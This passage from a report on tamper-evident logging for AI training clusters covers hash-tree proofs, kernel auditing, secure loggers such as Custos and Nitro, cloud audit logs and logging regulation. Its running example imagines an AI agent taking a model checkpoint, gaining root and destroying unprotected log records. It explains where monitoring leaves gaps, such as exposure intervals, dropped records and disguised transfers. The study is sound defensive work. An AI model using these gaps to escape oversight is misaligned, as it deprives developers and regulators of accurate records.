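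A consistency proof shows that a later log contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose an auditor kept the head from when the log had six entries, which was H(H1-4, H5-6) in the form of the tree that later became standard. The log now has eight entries, and the server sends H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8. The auditor hashes the first two together and should get the old head. The auditor then hashes H5-6 with H7-8 to get H5-8, and H1-4 with H5-8, which should give the new head. If both heads match, the first six entries are unchanged, because both calculations use the same H1-4 and H5-6. If the server had changed entry 3 in the meantime, no three hashes would produce both heads.

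Proofs stay short because each extra hash doubles the number of entries that a tree can hold. Laurie (2012) gives the general rule in *Certificate Transparency*, a draft of the standard that brought such trees to the web. The procedure splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, takes the hash of the part without the entry, and repeats within the other part. Eight entries take three splits, since 2³ = 8, and a billion take at most 30, since 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824. With SHA-256, a proof for one entry in a billion needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

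Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on syslog records from thirteen servers in their department. They collected four million records over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to make 80 million. On one core of a 2.4 GHz processor, the prototype added 1,750 records a second and signed a new head for each. Signing took 83% of the time, and the rate would have been 10,500 records a second if the signatures had been computed elsewhere. The tree added 13.6 GB to a log of 14.0 GB.

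Inclusion proofs averaged about 3 KB, partly because each hash came with data for searching. The prototype produced 8,600 proofs a second for records among the latest five million, but only 32 a second for records chosen from the whole log, because it had to wait for the disk. The slower rate is still fast enough for an investigator who wants proofs for a few hundred old records.

In an access log, the search data could be a flag that the storage server puts on every read of a checkpoint. Each hash in the tree then also carries a flag if any entry below it has one, and the hash above it is computed from those flags as well. When an auditor asks for all flagged entries, the server can skip a branch only by showing that it has no flag. A developer could use this to prove that its log contains exactly one read of a checkpoint, provided the flags were correct when the entries were added. The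 same method lets an operator delete records whose retention period has passed and prove that it deleted nothing else.

These logs reveal alteration only if someone checks them. Whoever controls the server can change the entries beneath a particular head if they know that nobody will examine it. Crosby and Wallach therefore required clients to pass each new head to auditors immediately, and assumed that at least one auditor was honest. Auditors can check at random, because this will almost certainly catch regular cheating.

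### Certificate Transparency

The first large deployment of such logs recorded website certificates rather than access. Browsers use these certificates to confirm that they have reached the real site. The companies that issue them, called certificate authorities, may issue one that the site's owner never requested if they make a mistake or suffer a break-in. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013), published as RFC 6962, specified public logs in which owners could find such certificates.

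A log gives each certificate it accepts a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a set time, typically a day. The operator regularly publishes a signed tree head, and anyone can request inclusion and consistency proofs. Outside monitors download all the entries and look for certificates that shouldn't exist. Outside auditors check that particular certificates are in the log and that each new head extends the old one. If the operator never adds a certificate to the tree, the timestamp proves that it broke its promise.

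Monitoring works because someone outside the log can check its entries against what they already know. A website's owner knows which certificates they ordered, so they can recognise a false one. Access logs rarely have such a reader. An outsider who sees the record of the read at 02:14 can't tell whether anyone authorised it. The closest equivalent would be the researcher, who could review all activity under their account and spot anything they didn't do.

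Version 2.0 of the standard, which the IETF published in late 2021, kept the signed tree heads and both kinds of proof, but most log operators did not adopt it. By 2025 they were moving to a simpler design that publishes the tree as ordinary files, from which users compute the proofs themselves. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, announced that year that it would close its RFC 6962 logs. Firefox began requiring proof that certificates had been logged in February 2025, years after Chrome did.

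The technique has also spread beyond certificates. Trillian, a general program for running such logs, uses the same kind of tree, according to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*. The technique is much less common in AI systems. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tools that record agents' actions and found that none protected its stored records cryptographically, although several research designs from that year put agent logs into such trees.

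### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can pass every test described so far by keeping two logs. It shows its own security staff a log that contains the storage server's record of the 02:14 read, and shows a regulator one that omits it. Both logs are append-only and have valid signatures and proofs. This is called a split view, and nobody who sees only one version can detect it.

A company's security staff and a regulator can compare tree heads to detect whether the operator has shown them different logs. If they hold different heads for logs of the same length, the operator has signed two histories. If the lengths differ, they can ask for a consistency proof between the heads, which the operator can't produce if the histories conflict. A later draft by Laurie relies on such comparisons. But the parties have to find each other, and a regulator and a company's security staff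 may never exchange heads.

A witness compares tree heads for a log's readers. It stores the last tree head it signed for each log. When the operator submits a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof from the old head to the new, and countersigns only if the proof is correct. Readers accept only heads that enough witnesses have signed.

The number of signatures readers should require depends on the number of witnesses, because an operator could show different versions of the log to different witnesses. If there are n witnesses and readers require q signatures, any two accepted heads have at least 2q − n signers in common. With five witnesses and two required signatures, that number is negative, so the operator could get two honest witnesses to sign each version without any of them noticing. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses must have signed both versions,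 so the operator would have to corrupt three of the five.

Witnesses need only tree heads and proofs, which consist of hashes, so a developer could use outside witnesses without showing them any access records. However, the proof for entry 3 reveals h4, and if access records are short and predictable, someone could guess the contents of entry 4 by hashing likely candidates until one matches. Adding a random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

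RFC 6962 did not include witnesses, and in 2025 browsers still accepted certificate logs without them. A private access log needs witnesses more than a public certificate log does, because far fewer people see its tree heads.

### Integrity and truth

All these methods show that a record hasn't changed since its author committed to it, but they can't show that it was true at that time. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client could put garbage in the log, which the tree would then preserve. Similarly, in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's design, an operator who holds the signing key can sign a false record of an agent's run, and no later check will detect it.

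Suppose five witnesses signed the storage log's tree head at 02:15, and a year later the developer proves that this tree head covered the record of the 02:14 read. The developer can't have invented the record after 02:15. But the user number in it came from the agent's host and may be false. Whoever controlled the storage server could also have changed the record before the tree head covered it, an interval of up to a minute.

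Omissions are even harder to detect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) states that completeness is not a goal of its system, which protects only the events that reach it. If an administrator switched off the storage server's logging from 02:16 to 02:30, the tree would have no entries for those fourteen minutes. Every proof would still be valid, and a search of the log for a second checkpoint read would correctly return nothing, even if one had occurred during the gap.

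## Recording sessions and system events, 2010–2025

A hash tree cannot protect a record that an intruder removes before it reaches the tree, and intruders do attack records. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) cites an industry survey in which 72% of incident response specialists had come across tampered logs.

Most of the detail about activity on a training cluster comes from session recording, which captures what a person typed and saw, and kernel auditing, which captures the system calls that programs made.

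### Recording at the login gateway

Stoll's method of copying the line doesn't work on SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, because SSH encrypts the traffic. A recording gateway gets around this by acting as the far end of the user's connection:

1. The researcher's SSH program connects to the gateway, which checks the researcher's credentials and decrypts the traffic.
2. The gateway opens another encrypted connection to the target host, often with a short-lived credential of its own.
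3. It passes keystrokes in one direction and screen output in the other, and writes a copy to a file with the time of each piece.
4. It sends the file to separate storage, either during the session or at the end.

An investigator can replay the file at its original speed or search it for a command. Some gateways also record database queries and Kubernetes commands, storing each request and its response instead of a screen. Many gateways store only the output of a terminal session, because recorded keystrokes would include passwords, which the screen normally doesn't show.

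Someone with root on the target host can't alter a recording that the gateway made. But the gateway handles every session in plain text and can connect to every host behind it, so an intruder who takes it over gains access to far more than the recordings. And if the gateway uploads a recording only when the session ends, it holds the only copy of the researcher's session, which lasts from 18:40 to 19:10, for half an hour.

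A gateway records only what passes through it. In the running example, it would show the researcher submitting the job and logging out. There was no session at 02:14 because the scheduler had started the agent, and the agent's request went directly from its host to the storage service. Scheduled jobs and calls between services, which make up much of a cluster's traffic, take similar direct routes. Even during a session, the recording may show the command that started a script but not what the script did.

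### Recording on the target host

A recorder on the target host sits between the user's command shell and the terminal. It captures a session whether the user connected through the gateway, from another host or at the machine's own console. If the host recorder has a session that the gateway recorder doesn't, somebody bypassed the gateway.

The machine being recorded makes the recording, so anyone with root access to it can change the file before a copy is sent to another machine. A recorder attached to terminals also misses programs that run without one, such as scheduled jobs, background services and the agent in the example.

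### How a system call becomes a record

Kernel auditing covers these programs because they all depend on the kernel. A program can't open a file by itself. It has to make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do it, and the kernel can record the request whatever the program's author intended. Linux gained its audit system in order to pass certification under a profile that had replaced the Orange Book's C2 class. It works like this:

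1. An administrator loads rules into the kernel, such as "record every opening of a file under /ckpt".
2. A program makes a system call, and the kernel carries it out or refuses.
3. As the call ends, the kernel compares it with the rules and builds a record if one matches.
4. The kernel puts the record in a buffer in memory.
5. A separate program called auditd collects the record, writes it to disk and may forward it to a remote log server.

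For the 02:14 read, the kernel of the agent's host might produce these two lines, shortened here:

`type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1773281649.482:90417): syscall=257 success=yes ppid=8801 pid=8844 auid=4294967295 uid=5012 exe="/usr/bin/python3"`

`type=PATH msg=audit(1773281649.482:90417): name="/ckpt/91000"`

The long number is the time in seconds since 1970, and the serial number after it links the lines. System call 257 opens a file. The record also contains the process number, the number of the process that started it, the program and the user number.

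The *auid* field is the most useful one for attribution. The kernel sets it when a person logs in and keeps it when that person switches to root, so it would have shown which user rebooted the machine as "root" in the handbook's sample log. But a value of 4294967295 means the field was never set, which often happens when a scheduler starts a job, because nobody logged in on that host. An investigator would have user number 5012, which the job inherited, but would need the scheduler's records to link the process to the researcher's submission.

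The record also shows that the agent opened the checkpoint, but not how much of it the agent read. Linux's file rules cover only the opening because reads are separate system calls, and reading a one-terabyte file a megabyte at a time takes about a million of them. Only the storage service's byte count can show whether the agent read the whole file or a few lines at the start.

### What kernel auditing costs

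Paccagnella and colleagues found that auditd took an average of 5.67 microseconds to process one event. A busy server can make hundreds of thousands of system calls a second. If the audit rules matched 100,000 of those calls each second, auditd would need more than half of one processor core. With a broad set of rules loaded, the team couldn't run two standard performance tests because Linux's audit system couldn't handle the load.

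Storing audit records is also expensive. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditd's records averaged 850 bytes in a simulation of a mail server. At 5,000 records a second, one host would produce 367 GB a day.

Many newer tools, such as Falco and Tetragon, use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel. The kernel first checks that each program can't loop forever or access memory it shouldn't, then compiles it and runs it whenever a chosen system call occurs. The tool's author decides what to record and how to encode it. Zhao and colleagues reduced the average record in the mail simulation to 24 bytes, which would cut the daily volume to about 10 GB.

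Either kind of tool can lose records, because the kernel adds them to a fixed-size buffer that fills up if the collecting program falls behind. Linux's audit system first makes the calling program wait briefly. If there is still no room, it discards the record and adds one to a count of losses. The administrator decides in advance whether the kernel should then do nothing more, print a warning (the default) or halt the machine. An eBPF tool generally discards the record, and it counts losses only if its author programmed it to. An investigator needs that count to judge what a missing record means. A log with no second read and no losses is evidence that no second read took place, but the same log is very weak evidence if 40,000 records were lost that night.

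### The exposure interval

The exposure interval is the time between an event and the moment its record becomes protected. Until then, whoever controls the host can remove or rewrite the record without anyone being able to tell.

Suppose a host produces 5,000 records a second and forwards them to a remote log server once a second. A record waits up to one second, or half a second on average. An intruder who gains root just before a transfer finds 5,000 unprotected records, and one who gains it at a random moment finds about 2,500:

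exposed records = records per second × seconds since the last transfer

These 5,000 records are likely to show how the intruder got root because they are the newest, though they are a tiny share of a day's 432 million. In the running example, the record of the 02:14 read left the host almost six minutes before the takeover at 02:20, but the records of the commands that gave the agent root may still have been waiting to be sent.

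Sending every record immediately would shorten the time it is exposed, but *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) found that this slows a machine too much to be practical. Existing systems therefore protected records in batches, sometimes tens of seconds after creating them. At 5,000 records a second, a 30-second batch leaves as many as 150,000 records exposed.

A cryptographic proof protects a record by making changes detectable, but only a copy on another machine preserves the record if the original is deleted. Each kind of protection has its own exposure interval, and research from 2020 onwards shortened one interval or the other.

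### Custos: an enclave that signs the log

Paccagnella and colleagues presented Custos in early 2020. The system relies on an enclave, an area of memory that the processor shields from all other software, including the operating system. Intel sold processors with this feature, which it called SGX.

In Custos, auditd passes each record it receives to the enclave, which adds it to a running hash. At intervals, another machine issues a challenge, and the enclave signs the hash of the current block of records with a key that never leaves the enclave. The host returns the records with the signature. If an intruder with root has changed or deleted anything in the block, the signature doesn't match, and the intruder can't make a new one without the key. Custos gets forward integrity by keeping the key in the enclave, whereas earlier schemes erased old keys.

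Hashing takes much less computation than signing, so the enclave could process more than a million events a second, compared with 1,266 for an earlier enclave design on the same hardware. Most test applications ran less than 2% slower than with ordinary Linux auditing, and the worst case was 6.4%. These percentages don't include the slowdown from auditing itself.

The machines in a Custos network challenge one another at random and keep copies of the records they check. Paccagnella and colleagues replayed a recorded attack on one of 100 machines, each of which challenged four others every ten seconds. The intruder erased the log immediately after gaining root, and the next challenge exposed the erasure three seconds later. By then other machines had copies of everything except the last two seconds, which included the records of how the intruder got root.

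This was a light load, averaging 32 events a second on each machine. Custos also relies on some machines remaining uncompromised. If an attacker controls half of a 100-machine network and four machines copy each block, the chance that the attacker controls all four is about 6%. If root access to one host in a training cluster gives root access to all of them, the attacker can delete every copy, so some copies have to be stored on machines outside the cluster.

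False alarms would also be a problem, because Custos can't distinguish a crash from an intruder killing the logging program, and hosts in large clusters crash regularly. Custos also depends on auditd, so records the kernel discards never reach the enclave.

### KennyLoggings: proof before the record waits

Later in 2020, some of the same researchers showed that Custos and other secure loggers began protecting records too late. In *Logging to the Danger Zone*, Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) measured a delay of 25 to 250 milliseconds between a system call and the arrival of its record at the logging program. During that delay, the record sits unprotected in the kernel's buffer. At 5,000 records a second, this leaves 125 to 1,250 records exposed. The researchers demonstrated that an intruder who got root quickly enough could remove records of the break-in from the buffer before they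 reached the secure logger.

Their defence, KennyLoggings, moves the cryptography into the kernel. The kernel carries out the system call, builds the record and attaches a message authentication code before the record enters the buffer. The kernel then erases the record's key, as in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, so the keys for the records of a break-in no longer exist by the time the intruder has root. The design requires trust in the kernel until an intruder takes it over, and in an outside verifier that holds the first key.

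This adds 340 nanoseconds to each recorded call. At 5,000 records a second, there would almost never be a record without a code. *Logging to the Danger Zone* reports a slowdown of 8% to 11% for applications that generate many records. The slowdown grows when many threads make calls at once, because they all wait for the same key. Reading a single byte took 20% longer in the lightest test and 48% longer in the heaviest.

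KennyLoggings saves time by computing keys in advance, which leaves about 3.2 MB of secrets in kernel memory. It also requires a kernel modification that administrators have to maintain through every update. More seriously, it stores the codes unencrypted next to the records. Zhao and colleagues point out that this permits the truncation attack that Ma and Tsudik had described twelve years earlier.

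QuickLog2, a faster successor from *Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan, 2022), combines all the codes into one. This prevents truncation, but as with Ma and Tsudik's combined tag, an auditor can't tell which record someone altered.

### HardLog: a separate device for the records

HardLog, which Ahmad and colleagues published in 2022, preserves the newest records rather than only proving that somebody deleted them. It stores them on a small computer connected to the host, which in the prototype was an inexpensive development board. The host can add records to the device but can't rewrite them, so someone with root on the host can't change or delete records already on the device.

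Before a rare, security-critical call, such as starting a new program, HardLog makes the host wait until the device has every record so far. To limit the slowdown, it lets the host continue without waiting on ordinary calls, and the records reach the device within 15 milliseconds. At 5,000 records a second, at most about 75 would be exposed during that delay. The slowdown averaged 6.3% across a range of applications.

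In the running example, the device would probably hold the commands that the agent ran to get root, even if the agent wiped the host's disk a moment later. The trusted components are the device and, until the takeover, the kernel that feeds it. Each host needs its own device, so a cluster the size of Lablup's would need 63. Someone other than the cluster's administrators would have to control them.

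Zhao and colleagues left HardLog out of their tests because it needs extra hardware, so its losses under heavy load are hard to compare with those of other systems. They tested NoDrop, which uses a feature of Intel processors to isolate records in memory and makes programs wait rather than lose any records. It slowed programs about ten times as much as their own design did. *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that needs no extra device because it uses the access controls of ARM processors to lock records in memory. Switching those controls frequently still takes time when a machine produces many records.

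### Nitro: fewer lost records

By 2025, the best software designs had almost eliminated the delay before a record gets its proof, but they lost most of their records under load. Zhao and colleagues ran stress tests with 16 threads on virtual machines with 36 processor cores. They compared QuickLog2 with their own system, Nitro, and with eAudit, a fast eBPF recorder that has no cryptographic protection. They also tested a version of eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added and without its usual priority for critical records. The table shows the share of log data lost in three of the seven tests.

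| Test | QuickLog2 | eAudit with cryptography added | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Repeated reads and writes | 98.0% | 52.1% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 9.8% | 0% | 0% |

These workloads are extreme, but a log that has lost 94% of its records is poor evidence even if the remaining records are provably intact. An intruder's actions could go unrecorded without any tampering.

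Nitro runs entirely in eBPF, so it needs no modified kernel. As a system call occurs, it builds the compact record and computes a code for it at the same time. It then adds the code to a running tag:

T(i) = T(i−1) ⊕ MAC of record i under K(i)

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which combines two numbers bit by bit. Applying it twice with the same number restores the original. After each record, the kernel derives a new key and secret state from the current state, then overwrites the old ones.

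Nitro also periodically stores a copy of the tag on disk, encrypted as T(i) ⊕ X(i), where X(i) is a mask it uses once and then erases. Suppose it stores a copy every 100 records and the agent alters record 940. An auditor who has the first key recomputes the tags and finds that the copy at record 900 matches and the one at 1,000 doesn't. The first 900 records are therefore genuine. The agent can't cut the log off at record 900 instead, because it would need the unencrypted T(900), and Nitro has erased the mask needed to decrypt it. Zhao and colleagues replayed two kinds of attack 20 times each, and Nitro detected the tampering and identified the unaltered records every time.

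Nitro gets most of its speed by giving each processor core its own key, state and tag, so that cores don't wait for one another. This requires keeping a larger secret in memory, about 1.2 KB instead of 32 bytes, but still far less than KennyLoggings' 3.2 MB. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than that of earlier systems across the stress tests, and 2 to 10 times lower on everyday applications.

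The other part comes from moving records less often. Each core passes its records to a shared buffer every 200 milliseconds, and the buffer passes them to the logging program once a second. A record may therefore stay in memory for about 1.2 seconds, longer than the delay that made earlier systems vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues accept this because the record already has its code, so nobody can change it unnoticed. But an intruder can still destroy it. At 5,000 records a second, the agent could destroy as many as 6,000 at 02:20, including those that show how it got root. An auditor could prove that records were missing but not what they contained. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest combining a system like theirs with storage that can't be rewritten, such as HardLog's.

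Lost records also complicate the proof. If the buffer overflows after Nitro has added a record's code to the tag, the auditor's check will presumably fail just as it would after a deletion, and a defence lawyer could reasonably ask which had happened.

### Cloud audit logs

When a developer rents its cluster or storage, the cloud company can keep a record outside the developer's machines. Amazon Web Services introduced its audit log, CloudTrail, in 2013, and Google and Microsoft offer equivalents.

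These logs separate control-plane events, which concern the account's configuration, from data-access events, which concern the data itself. Creating a machine, granting access to stored data and switching off a log are control-plane events, while reading a stored file is a data-access event. The major providers record most control-plane changes automatically. They generally don't log reads from storage until the customer turns that logging on, because there are so many reads and the customer usually pays to log them.

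By default, the cloud log would show who gave the agent's job permission to read the checkpoints, possibly months earlier, but it would have no record of the read at 02:14, and nobody could recover one later.

When data-access logging is on, CloudTrail records the time of each read, the identity used, the source address, the file's name and the number of bytes sent. Programs usually fetch large files in pieces, so reading an 800 GB checkpoint in 100 MB pieces would leave 8,000 records. An investigator can add up the bytes to show that the agent took the whole file, which the kernel's record of the file being opened can't show. If every job on the cluster shares one identity, the record identifies the cluster but not the researcher or the agent. If the cluster reads its checkpoints through a rented file system instead of directly from cloud storage, the individual reads usually don't appear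 in the cloud log.

CloudTrail delivers its log files to storage that the customer controls, where the customer's administrators could edit them. To make such edits detectable, Amazon can deliver a digest file every hour. The digest lists the hash of each log file from that hour and links to the previous digest, and Amazon signs it with a key that the customer never has. Amazon delivers a digest even for an hour without events, so an investigator can tell such an hour from one whose log files somebody deleted.

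Digests only reveal deletions. To prevent them, the customer can use an object lock, the cloud version of write-once storage. Amazon's lock has a weaker mode, which administrators with a special permission can override, and a stricter one, which nobody in the account can lift before the set date. Even in the stricter mode, closing the account eventually deletes the files.

This arrangement protects well against the agent, an intruder or a dishonest employee of the developer, none of whom can forge Amazon's signature. The record still depends on the developer, which decides whether to log reads. It also requires trust in the provider, which produces the records, computes the hashes and holds the signing key. The provider may have a stake in the outcome, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The digests go only to the customer, so unless the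 customer passes them on, no outsider could notice if the provider signed a second version.

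## Logging duties for critical infrastructure, 2003–2026

Most companies may decide for themselves what to record about their own systems, so a developer that never turns on read logging for its cloud storage usually breaks no law. The main exceptions are operators of critical infrastructure, which is roughly the services a country can't do without, such as electricity and water. Whether an AI training cluster counts as critical infrastructure depends on the country and often on who owns the building.

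### Are data centres critical infrastructure?

A 2001 US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Presidential directives divide it into 16 sectors. Data centres have no sector of their own, but many would fall under information technology or communications. Being classed as critical infrastructure creates few duties by itself. Logging rules come from the regulators of particular sectors, and information technology has no such regulator, so the operator of a private training cluster in the US has no general duty to keep access logs.

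The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, places duties on "essential" and "important" entities, which include medium-sized and large providers of cloud and data-centre services. The directive's preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. An AI data centre is therefore covered if a cloud company rents it out, but probably not if the AI developer owns it. A developer that sells access to its models online could arguably count as a cloud provider, since the directive treats software offered as a service as cloud computing.

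The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gave operators more government support in a crisis but no logging duties. The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 already apply to cloud platforms, which must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

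The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend those regulations to data centres, with the communications regulator Ofcom in charge. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, it would cover a standalone data centre with at least 1 megawatt (MW) of computing equipment, or at least 10 MW if a company runs the data centre only for its own needs. A host with eight accelerators draws roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts at full load, so Lablup's 63 hosts would need less than 1 MW, and Meta's 24,000 accelerators about 30 MW or more. The largest private training sites would therefore fall under the Bill, while coverage of smaller clusters would depend on the capacity of the data centre that houses them.

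The Bill was not yet law in late November 2026. The House of Lords had defeated the government on it twice in October, and a Lords committee called its scope limited (Martin, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). On 24 November the Commons was voting on the Lords' changes and rejected one further amendment by 278 votes to 93 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*, 2026). Even after royal assent, the new duties would start only through secondary legislation (Gowling WLG, *Regulating data centres*, 2026). The Bill's content may also change, as ministers announced in October that they would explore strengthening it against AI-related risks and consider how companies might report near misses (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026).

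A data centre covered by logging duties may still not produce useful access logs. Many operators provide power, cooling and locked doors, while a tenant owns and runs the machines. Such an operator can record who entered the hall and when, but it can't record who read a checkpoint because it has no view of the tenant's storage.

### Electricity: ninety days of logins

The North American grid has some of the oldest binding rules on access logs. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the industry, adopted a temporary cybersecurity standard in 2003. In 2008 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. They apply to companies that own or operate the high-voltage grid. A data centre that only buys electricity generally falls outside them.

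Under Requirement R4 of the standard CIP-007-6, operators must log successful logins, failed logins and other failed access attempts, and malicious code, as far as their equipment can detect and record them. They must set alerts for malicious code and for logging failures. For the more important systems, they must keep the logs for 90 days where technically feasible. At sites in the highest category, operators must also review a summary or sample of the logs at least every 15 days to look for incidents that the alerts missed.

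If R4 applied to the training cluster in the running example, the operator would have to log the researcher's 18:40 login but not the 02:14 read, because R4's list doesn't include successful file reads. The retention period is also short, given that the Berkeley intruder of 1986 was active for months before anyone there noticed him. If the read took place on 12 March, the operator could delete the login record on 10 June.

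R4 doesn't specify how operators must protect the logs from alteration. Other CIP standards provide some protection by restricting access to the systems that control and monitor logins, but they don't require proof that a particular record is unchanged.

FERC addressed this more directly in 2023, when it ordered NERC to write a standard for monitoring traffic inside a utility's protected network. FERC wanted the standard to include measures to make it harder for attackers to remove evidence from compromised devices. A network monitor can do this because it runs on separate equipment, like Stoll's printers.

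The resulting standard, CIP-015-1, requires operators to collect network data, detect unusual activity and evaluate it. They must protect the data against unauthorised deletion or modification. FERC approved it in 2025, but control centres have until October 2028 to comply and other covered sites until 2030. FERC also told NERC to extend the standard to access-control and monitoring systems outside the protected network.

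The standard has a serious weakness as a source of evidence because operators must keep only the data connected with unusual activity, and only until they have finished dealing with that activity. If the agent disguised a transfer at 02:20 as a scheduled backup and the monitor classed it as normal, the operator could discard the record, and an investigator who learned of the theft in May might find nothing.

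FERC can impose penalties of more than $1.5 million per violation per day, though settlements are far smaller than that rate would allow. In 2019 one utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards.

### NIST's controls and their blanks

Federal information-security law requires US agencies to choose their security measures from a NIST catalogue called Special Publication 800-53. Cloud companies that want to sell to agencies must meet a version of it through a programme called FedRAMP. An AI developer with no government customers does not have to follow it.

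Unlike R4, the catalogue leaves blanks in many of its controls. The control on event logging requires an agency to specify which events its systems will log. The control on review leaves the interval blank, which FedRAMP fills with "at least weekly". AU-11 leaves the retention period blank, requiring only that it be long enough to support investigations and meet other rules. A storage administrator could comply by keeping a full record of every checkpoint read, or no record of reads if the agency's list omits them.

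AU-9 protects the logs. Its basic text requires organisations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when they detect any of these. The stronger measures are optional additions:

| Addition to AU-9 | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|
| Only some privileged users may manage logging | Moderate and high |
| Copies on a physically separate system | High |
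| Cryptographic protection of integrity | High |
| Write-once media | None |
| Two people must approve moving or deleting specified audit records | None |

NIST has a baseline, or starting set of controls, for each level of damage a breach could do (low, moderate or high). It built its overlay for large computing clusters on the moderate baseline. In that baseline, the control AU-9 limits who can manage the logs but doesn't require a separate copy or cryptographic protection. An agency can add both, but if it doesn't, a small group of administrators may still be able to rewrite all the logs.

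NIST's AU-10 control, which appears only in the high baseline, requires evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed a given action. This is called non-repudiation, meaning that the person can't credibly deny the action later. Non-repudiation calls for a digital signature rather than a message authentication code, and someone must also link the signing key to a person.

AU-10 is relevant to AI agents because its wording mentions processes. In the running example, a signature by the researcher's key would show that the read happened under the researcher's authority, but not that the researcher ordered it or even knew about it. To prove that, the system would have to bind the agent's own identity to the researcher's instructions and sign both.

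If a system fails these controls, agency officials can refuse it permission to operate, and a cloud company can lose its federal authorisation, but the agency is not fined.

### The European rule for cloud companies

NIS2 itself contains little detail on logging. The specific rules are in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which the European Commission adopted in October 2024 for cloud companies, data-centre providers and several other digital services.

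Companies must first use a risk assessment to decide which assets need logging. The logs must include, "where appropriate", network traffic, logins, changes to users and their permissions, access to systems and applications, and everything administrators do from privileged accounts. They must also include access to critical configuration and backup files. A checkpoint is arguably a backup file, since a job restarts from it after a failure, but the regulation doesn't mention model weights, and a company could reasonably read it differently.

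Companies must also record when someone starts, stops or pauses a log. This would help identify periods when logging was off, which hash trees can't do. If an administrator switched off the storage server's logging from 02:16 to 02:30, there should be a record of both the stop and the restart. That record is useful only if the administrator can't delete it, so it matters more that the regulation also requires a separate system to monitor whether the logging systems are available. Logging systems must also have backups, and their clocks must agree as far as feasible.

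The regulation requires companies to protect logs against unauthorised access and changes but doesn't name a method. Companies must keep logs for a "predefined period" and review them "regularly", but they choose the period and the interval. One cloud company could keep access records for 30 days while another kept the same kind of records for three years, and both would comply if each could defend its choice to a regulator.

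Enforcement depends on national law, which many countries were late to adopt. The Dutch law took effect on 15 August 2026 and applies to an estimated 8,100 organisations, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). In France, the National Assembly passed its bill at first reading only on 17 November 2026. ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that a joint committee of both chambers still had to settle the text. The maximum fines in the French bill match the level set by NIS2. They are the higher of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and the higher of €7 million or 1.4% for important ones.

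### CIRCIA and the duty to preserve

The US Congress took another approach in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Companies in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. They would then have to preserve the relevant data, but the act does not require them to log anything in advance.

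These duties begin only when a final rule takes effect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed one in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. Under the proposal, companies would have to keep log entries, network data, forensic images and similar material for at least two years after their latest required report, and protect them with reasonable safeguards against deletion and alteration. They wouldn't have to create records they didn't already have.

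The proposal would cover most companies in the 16 sectors above the government's small-business limits, and some smaller ones. A large AI developer could well qualify as an information technology company, and theft of its weights could count as a serious loss of confidentiality. After the 02:14 read, such a developer would have to save any storage log it still had. It would have nothing to save if it had never switched on read logging or had deleted the records after 30 days.

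The law also gives CISA few immediate sanctions. It can request information from a company it suspects of failing to report, then issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

### How the US government rewrote its own rule

The federal government set much more detailed logging rules for itself after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software and reached several agencies. Many agencies didn't have the logs to work out what the intruders had done. In May 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to protect their logs with cryptographic methods and periodically check them against their hashes for as long as they kept them.

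The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, put this into practice in August 2021 with memorandum M-21-31. The memorandum listed many types of log and set three levels of maturity for agencies to reach within one year, 18 months and two years. The lowest level included protecting and validating logs. Agencies had to keep most listed records for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. They also had to keep 72 hours of full network traffic, which takes a lot of storage on a busy network.

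The Government Accountability Office found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the top level, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). Over a dozen hadn't met even the most basic requirements, according to FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic*. Agencies blamed staff shortages and technical difficulties, among other things.

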